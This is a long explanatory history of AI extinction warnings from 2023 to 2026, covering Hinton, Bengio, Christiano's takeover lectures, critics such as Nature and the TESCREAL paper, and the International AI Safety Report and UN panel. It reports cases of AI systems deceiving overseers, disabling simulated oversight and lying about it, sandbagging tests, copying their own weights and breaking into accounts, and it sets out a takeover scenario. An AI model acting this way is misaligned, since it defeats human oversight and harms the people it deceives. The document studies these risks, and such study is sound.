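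Two scandals followed. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, embarrassed people close to effective altruism. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, in which he called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The scandals can't explain the hiring freeze, which began about two years before either of them, but they probably didn't help the institute find another home. Its staff discussed a move to the physics faculty, without success.

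Disagreement over what counted as good work is the explanation that best fits the whole period. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the philosophers' "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was ideas that could improve the world. The institute had also grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, thought a good part of its research was simply low quality. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

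Oxford evidently still wanted research on the future of AI, but in a form it found easier to judge and manage. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and employed MacAskill, stayed open after Bostrom's institute closed. It worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new AI laboratory in the philosophy faculty, with different staff and more classical philosophy.

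The closure is even weaker evidence about other universities, where the technical side of the subject was part of computer science. Saphra, who had described her colleagues' suspicion of recruiters, told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students who wanted to work on it.

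## Scientists' public statements and the dispute over them, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning, began to say publicly that AI might end humanity. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. All three had signed the mild open letter of 2015, and soon afterwards Bengio had worried about "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger.

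### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, but he did not expect such a machine before 2070. In 2023, at 75, he left Google so that he could speak freely. He still had that doubt, but he told the *New York Times* in May that he no longer thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

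Hinton's reasons came partly from work on hardware. He had been looking for ways to run neural networks on analogue chips, which would use far less electricity than digital ones, and the work made him notice an advantage of digital machines. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy knows what any of them has learned. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to explain things to each other slowly in words. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

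He also put the largest language models at a trillion connections at most, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, seemed to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the standard way of training networks might therefore be a better learning method than the brain's, though he had assumed the opposite for decades.

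The argument about copies is solid, since anyone with a digital network can duplicate it. The argument about size is weaker, because GPT-4 had trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and so may have learned less from each page than a person would. Hinton answered that a trained model can learn a new task from only a few examples. Neither argument is about what a machine would want, so he relied there on Bostrom's point that control is useful for almost any goal.

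Bengio changed his mind about how soon AI could reach human-level intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had thought that neural networks were good at something like intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, which would take a long time to add. In April 2023 he explained on his blog why he had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and said he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". That July he told a US Senate hearing that researchers had once thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

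Yoshua Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (May 2023) rests on two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because the brain is itself a biological machine. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could also exchange knowledge with other computers much faster than people can talk. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent machine that pursues its own goals. This shows at most that the danger is possible, and Bengio did not claim to know how likely it was. He later wrote that researchers, himself included, find it psychologically hard to accept that their life's work might do harm.

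LeCun, who had the same training as Hinton and Bengio and shared the Turing Award with them, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought language models had little understanding of the physical world and could not really plan, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The pioneers of deep learning disagreed, so readers could not simply defer to them. Still, Hinton and Bengio were speaking against the value of their own work, and critics could not accuse them of not knowing how a neural network functions, as they had accused Hawking and Musk.

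### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published the letter Bengio had signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", language far blunter than anything in the institute's 2015 letter.

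More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). They included Russell, Musk and the physicist John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Yudkowsky refused to sign, writing in *Time* that six months was far too little and that everyone should shut down the large training runs. A week later, nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published a separate letter that acknowledged risks but did not ask for a pause. No major laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced a new AI company.

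On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice their concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to show how many experts shared it.

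Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a post from the day of release, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. After forged names turned up on the pause letter, the organisers of this statement confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

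The sentence was easy to sign because it was short. It gives no date, probability or remedy, and does not explain how extinction would happen. People who put the chance at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 could both sign, and the head of an AI company could sign and continue developing AI. But unlike the 2015 letter, it could not be read as a general call for good engineering. Anyone who signed had at least accepted that the risk was large enough to deserve the world's attention.

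### *Science*, the Nobel Prize and a call for prohibition

In May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" by Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and twenty-two others, including Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned that companies were moving from chatbots to autonomous systems that act in the world. People could irreversibly lose control of these systems, they wrote, and in the extreme case humanity could go extinct.

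Unlike the one-sentence statement, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" makes specific demands. It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety, and it calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It says developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, instead of regulators having to show that the systems are dangerous. It also calls on governments to prepare measures that take effect automatically if models reach certain dangerous abilities.

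*Science* ran the article as a Policy Forum, its format for arguments about policy, so the journal published the warning without adopting it, as it had with Wiener's in 1960. Wiener was a mathematician commenting on Samuel's program, and Samuel rebuked him. The lead authors in 2024, by contrast, included two of the people who had made deep learning work.

That October the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hinton and Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that made machine learning possible. The prize was not for Hinton's statements about the future, but it gave him a larger audience for them. In his banquet speech in Stockholm on 10 December, he spoke of a longer-term "existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. He said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of such beings, and that they were "no longer science fiction".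 Fifteen years earlier, the AAAI panel had associated the same fear with science-fiction authors.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was shorter and stricter than its pause letter. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, along with public figures ranging from the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon to Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, which would have been much harder for them because the prohibition would have stopped their companies' main project.

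The condition about consensus gave scientists something like a veto. But the signatories did not say which body would decide that a consensus existed, and the field might take decades to reach one, since prominent researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger.

### The statements of 2026

In March 2026 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) called for humans to stay in charge of AI, with support from trade unions, religious groups and campaigners, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In July Nobel laureates met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war, and called for global safeguards, according to Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*. The same month more than 200 economists and technology leaders, sixteen of them Nobel laureates, issued a warning about the economy rather than extinction, saying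 that AI could reshape it, according to Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote online that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases when speaking to the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI who followed with their own warnings. One Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

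These employees see unreleased models that outsiders don't, and they have little to gain financially from frightening the public. But AI companies have long recruited from a community that already believed in the danger, so the number of employees who believe in it is not fully independent evidence. Coxon's post is better evidence of what his colleagues think than of whether they are right.

Paul Christiano was among the researchers who backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

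Two months later Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton hosts. He began the first, on 9 November, by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and called this his most important sentence. He defined a takeover, in a passage quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

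According to Wells's subtitle, Christiano predicts that AI will probably kill most people, but this goes further than the words Wells quotes. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below 50 percent.

A few days later, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A steady 10 per cent a year is about 27 per cent over three years, so the coin flip implies that he expects the danger to grow, or that he was imagining a faster race. He did say that much of the risk was further out. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. These are personal judgements,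 as Bostrom's 25 per cent was in 2002, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

Unlike Bostrom in 2002, Christiano could describe something that had happened (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, broke into an email account and invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. Claude had an assigned task and no evident wish for power, yet it deceived people because deceiving them was useful. That is close to what Bostrom predicted from his argument about goals and means. But the agent operated on a small scale and people found out, so the case supports one step of the argument and is little evidence of whether a takeover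 would succeed.

In the second lecture, Christiano argued that an AI system could resist a government without fighting it openly, by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion. "A person on the street" could then not tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing AI. In the third lecture, he said that systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Bostrom had made the same point in the last step of his argument in *Superintelligence*.

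Hinton told the Toronto audience that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft of the results. If a company later slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to get ahead. Fixing the security might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people shared this view, and stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. The lectures were not statements by a scientific body either. The partners named on the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) are that foundation, a risk institute, an insurer and a telephone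 company.

### *Nature* and the argument about present harms

*Nature* responded to the statements of 2023 within a month, in an editorial of 27 June headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors found it odd that industry leaders would talk about the lethality of their own product, which tobacco and oil executives tend not to do. They argued that such talk "plays into the tech companies' agenda" by making the technology sound immensely powerful, encouraging countries to race for it, and letting a small, homogeneous group of executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate it. They also pointed out that biased software was already harming people in policing, welfare and hiring.

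Because an editorial is a journal's own opinion, *Nature* was endorsing the critics. Its editors argued that talking about extinction risk had bad effects, not really that the risk was low, and those effects could occur even if the risk were high. Their suspicion of company motives fits the May statement, which company heads signed, much better than the March letter, which asked those companies to pause training more powerful systems.

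The journal also published research on the subject. In January 2026 it published an experiment in which researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. One of the researchers was Owain Evans, who had spoken at the 2017 Asilomar conference. Publishing the result was consistent with the editorial because the study examined an existing model, but the experiment was also useful to anyone worried about later ones.

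Researchers who study discrimination and other social harms had complained first. The pause letter cited an article on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth colleague, who promptly objected to being associated with the letter. They wanted attention on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data, and they blamed people rather than imaginary "digital minds".

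Bristow and his colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. Critics of the extinction warnings say that existential risk draws money, students and sympathetic officials away from people working on harms AI already causes. Some of these critics had lost jobs for raising such harms at companies that now spoke warmly about safety. The people who fear extinction reply that their critics dismiss the danger without an argument, and that working only on present harms may be futile if AI goes on to end humanity. Bristow and his colleagues thought both sides were caricaturing each other, and pointed out that the two groups support many of the same policies.

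### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they reported three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, then rated their worry about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group.

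The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one budget has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while the critics were talking about years of coverage.

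In a December 2023 blog post, Erich Grunewald, a researcher sympathetic to AI safety, looked for evidence outside the laboratory that extinction warnings had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. He examined measures such as new policies, internet searches and the fundraising of organisations that work on present harms, and found little sign that these had suffered after the warnings became famous. But interest in all AI topics was rising steeply after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still have received less than they would have without the warnings. There is no year of ChatGPT without the warnings to compare against. The cuts to companies' ethics teams that Lazar and Nelson described in *Science* remain the best, though inconclusive, evidence for the critics' view.

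### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the warning for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they meant that people would stay in control of AI and that its effects would arrive over decades, not that it was unimportant.

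Their argument depends on separating three steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and everyone else changes how they work in order to use the products. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers. A sudden advance in a laboratory would therefore change the world only gradually.

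Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the warning confused intelligence with power. They argued that people get their power from tools and institutions as well as their brains, and will use AI as another tool. On this view, safety does not depend on giving a machine perfect goals. A company can limit an agent's access, keep logs, require approval for important actions and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, as engineers do with other unreliable components. Narayanan and Kapoor favored making society resilient over restricting who can build AI, which they feared would concentrate power in a few companies.

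This is the most developed alternative to the warning that any of its critics has produced, and it predicted, among other things, that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Christiano cited the hundreds of new mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month of 2026 as a reason for his alarm. Those results don't refute the theory, because using AI in mathematics doesn't require retraining a workforce. But AI research also happens mostly on computers, so it may be one of the activities where slow adoption offers the least protection. The agent on GitHub treated the human maintainers as an obstacle and tried to get round them, which is a problem for the proposed controls, although the fact that people caught it also supports them.

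### The argument from origins

The most hostile criticism came from Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024, is named after an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon, cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space, and the rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and concluded that the goal came out of the eugenics movement.

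Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how Gebru and Torres reached that conclusion. They read texts by leading figures, followed investigative reporting on who funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics. They divided eugenics into two waves and placed transhumanism in the second. The first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to let individuals improve themselves or their offspring within a generation.

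One link between the two waves is the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's summary of the paper's evidence. Gebru and Torres also quoted prejudiced remarks by prominent members, and described a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Bostrom's 1996 email is relevant here, as is a passage in his 2002 paper on existential risks that lists "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children and lower the intelligence of the species. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* draws attention to the passage. But Bostrom added in the 2002 paper that evolution was too slow for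 this to matter before other developments overtook it.

Gebru and Torres thought the hope and fear about AGI were linked, because the people who promised that it would bring utopia were often the people who warned that it might bring extinction, and both groups concluded that the right people should build it carefully. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, companies use the language of safety to "evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups. In their paper, Gebru and Torres advised building systems with a defined purpose. Nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do.

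That advice is sensible whether or not one accepts the history, and it resembles the Royal Society's preference for judging each application in its own field.

Gleiberman had made a related argument in 2023, with more attention to tactics. She cited a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to win support by concentrating on the safety of new technologies. She saw the turn to existential risk as "inoculation", in which promoters admit a project's dangers early so that critics can do less damage to it. Her best evidence is a 2003 essay by Bostrom, who wanted people to have the same technology he urged them to be careful with. He calculated that colonising nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, but argued that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because extinction would lose everything.

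Gleiberman also wrote that "intelligence explosion" had replaced "Singularity" to sound less eccentric. That may be so, but Good had used "intelligence explosion" in 1965, long before the Extropians existed, so the term was not coined to avoid association with them.

The criticism has continued. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complained that Bostrom described what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how anyone would create one, and saw no reason for a program with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The first complaint has some merit, but the second does not address Bostrom's claim, which was that domination could be a means to almost any purpose. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, reviewed a book that extends the argument about eugenics to the idea of machine intelligence itself.

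### The replies, and what origins can prove

Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was among those who replied to Gebru and Torres. He wrote his essay with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, and Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) lists it with "Conspiracy Theories" in the title. They accepted some criticisms of Silicon Valley but argued that each of the seven philosophies also had a progressive wing, which the acronym hides. Hughes is hardly neutral, but he helped organise the movement's left wing and knows it better than almost anyone.

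In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agreed that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. People in Silicon Valley often do not notice that they share these assumptions, and the acronym can help a confused outsider see them. However, Brennan objected that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they shared every belief. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise a galaxy.

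Brennan also disputed that people worry about AI risk because of the enormous number of future people at stake. Most people who work on AI risk expect the danger within their own lifetimes, and few would reorganise their lives around a chance of one in a billion. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone in thirty years has an ordinary reason to care. Brennan therefore thought the disagreement with Torres was mainly factual. Bristow and colleagues came to nearly the same conclusion about the wider quarrel, in which one side thinks uncontrollable machines are likely if development continues and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

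A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applied the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their language about false paradises to twentieth-century theology. The reply is clever, but it mainly shows that the method can be used against anyone, since most ideas have some disreputable origins. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed correlation and regression, and researchers who measure racial bias in AI systems use both. Galton's beliefs do not make their results false. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its source the genetic fallacy.

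The warning's origins are also more varied than the acronym suggests. Turing and Wiener gave the warning before the modern transhumanist movement existed, and Wiener's version does not require superintelligence. Hinton's reasons came from comparing digital networks with brains, and the strength of his argument about copying weights does not depend on transhumanist writing.

The origins of a claim matter when it rests on judgement instead of evidence that others can check. Christiano's estimate of 10 per cent and Bostrom's of 25 per cent both rest on judgement, so it is fair to ask who made them, what they hoped for and whom they listened to. Definitions can also contain value judgements. Bostrom counted technological arrest as an existential catastrophe, and a government that adopted the term might not notice this. Gebru and Torres were right to look for such influences, but what they found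 bears more on the decision to build AGI than on the warning about it, because someone who distrusts the builders' motives has, if anything, more reason to fear the result. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

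## Academies and international scientific assessments, 2023 to 2026

The people who signed the 2023 statements spoke only for themselves. The warning entered official scientific advice that November, when the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there named "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI, alongside misuse and cyberattacks, and agreed to support an international scientific assessment of the safety of advanced AI.

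### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Bengio has chaired the assessment from the start. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 experts, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

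More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A complete draft then went to two dozen senior advisers, an advisory panel of government nominees, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, so government nominees could not remove text they objected to.

Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated members of the advisory panel in 2024, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, joined them for the 2025 edition. Many of the nominees were scientists, but the United States nominated Saif Khan, an official at the Department of Commerce, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. In 2026 the list had 29 countries and no longer included the United States, although it has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers.

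Bengio took no input from companies for the interim edition, to avoid conflicts of interest. He later invited them to submit evidence because they drive most progress in AI and publish much of the research on its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. The reference lists mark company research with an asterisk so readers can see how much of the evidence about AI's dangers comes from companies that sell it.

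The interim edition accepted evidence that had not been peer reviewed if it came from original work that described its methods and limitations, answered objections in good faith and had influenced the scientific community. A stricter rule would have excluded much of the recent research on advanced models. But influence is a doubtful test of quality in a field where a fairly small group of researchers read and cite one another.

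Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, recorded a dissent in the interim edition. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He was the only nominee to record an objection, and the two full editions have no section for differing views.

Ministers wrote forewords to all three editions, but no government adopted the findings. A disclaimer in each edition separates the text even from the views of its chair. The 2026 edition also states that neither the report nor the advisory panel endorses any particular policy. The report is an assessment, and the thirty governments that nominated members of the panel did not endorse it by doing so.

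### Loss of control in the three editions

All three editions trace the worry about losing control of AI to Turing, Good and Wiener. In 2009 the chairs of the AAAI panel had traced it to futurists, science-fiction writers and the public. The writers' wording on the risk itself changed from one edition to the next:

| Edition | What loss of control means | Systems of the time | How experts divide |
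|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly doing harm | Experts broadly agree that they pose "no significant loss of control risk" | Some think it implausible, some likely, and some a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because it would be so severe |
| January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Experts broadly agree that they lack the necessary capabilities | Some think it implausible, some likely, and some a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention because of its severity |
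| February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | They show "early signs" of relevant capabilities, at levels too low to cause it | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention because of its severity |

The middle group's estimate of the likelihood of losing control changed from "low" to "modest" in 2025. The 2026 version merged that group with the people who think loss of control is likely, so a reader can no longer tell that some experts expect it to happen. Each camp appears only as "some" or "others," without numbers. The changes may reflect a shift in opinion or only a different choice of words.

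Extinction also became more prominent in later editions. In the interim edition's section on loss of control, the word appeared only in a quotation from the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which the edition noted does not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 edition listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign the statement. The summary at the head of its section also said that some experts take seriously the possibility of humanity's "marginalisation or extinction", and the 2026 edition repeated this. This describes what some experts believe, which is weaker than a finding that extinction is plausible.

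The interim report acknowledged that the evidence was weak. It said that no agreed method existed for assessing how likely loss of control was, and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace" the missing research. It also doubted that losing control of a system must end in catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without stopping the internet from working.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished two ways of losing control. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise, or come to trust them too much. In the active kind, a system works against its overseers, perhaps by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. The passive kind is close to what Wiener feared in 1960. Most of the section covers the active kind because researchers had discussed it more.

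Active loss of control requires a system that can undermine its overseers and does so. The assessment tied its forecast of that ability to the speed of progress. If AI advanced extremely rapidly, nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities within several years; otherwise, they were unlikely to appear that soon. The assessment did not predict how fast AI would advance.

They described several experiments on whether a system would use such abilities. In one, researchers trained a model to summarise texts using ratings from people who had little time to check its work. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included invented quotations. In another, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to go to a location, which had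 looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

The report also discussed mathematical work on Bostrom's claim that very different goals call for the same means. In these models, most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system has a reason to avoid its overseer's control. But some of the main models assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training, and developers do not choose goals at random. The report judged that the results supported the concern but did not show that such behaviour was likely in practice.

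By 2026 there were more experiments to report. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that the task might be a test and considered whether to fail on purpose. In a study of self-copying, a model moved what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server.

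The researchers had arranged many of these situations to see whether the behaviour was possible, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The writers said so, and added that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In tests of replication, for instance, models were good at some of the steps needed to obtain computing power but could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks.

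The 2026 edition added a third condition for loss of control, which is that people deploy the system where it can do damage. A customer-service chatbot has fewer opportunities to do damage than an agent with access to a cloud-computing account, even if the same model runs both. Governments and companies can act on this condition by limiting what a system can access, without first settling what goals future systems will have. The 2026 edition warned, however, that competition discourages such limits.

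The 2026 report also covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It dropped the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and loss of control became one of eight risks instead of one of thirteen. Critics who think attention to extinction crowds out present harms could fairly object. Bengio answered that the evidence on frontier risks is thinnest and most in need of analysis, and that a new UN panel would cover the wider effects.

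### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two Americans sit on the panel despite the US vote, because members serve in a personal capacity and not as their countries' representatives. The panel also has two Chinese members.

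The panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covers many subjects, including loss of control, children's rights, jobs, languages and the gap between rich and poor countries. The panel states in the executive summary that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some agents have already broken them. It also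 warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary does not mention extinction or estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The members declared a "broad consensus" but did not expect every member to endorse every point. The co-chairs went a little further in the press release. Bengio, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel's summary mentions the lack of a guarantee only in relation to whether agents obey instructions.

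Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel defined AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and left out the people who design and train them. He thought many governments would copy the definition, which could make it harder to hold anyone accountable. This matters particularly for loss of control, because readers may take the phrase to mean that a machine escaped when in fact a company gave it too much access. The panel does recognise human choices elsewhere, and Salvaggio quotes its finding that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm.

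In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and released an unedited version on 21 September so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could read it.

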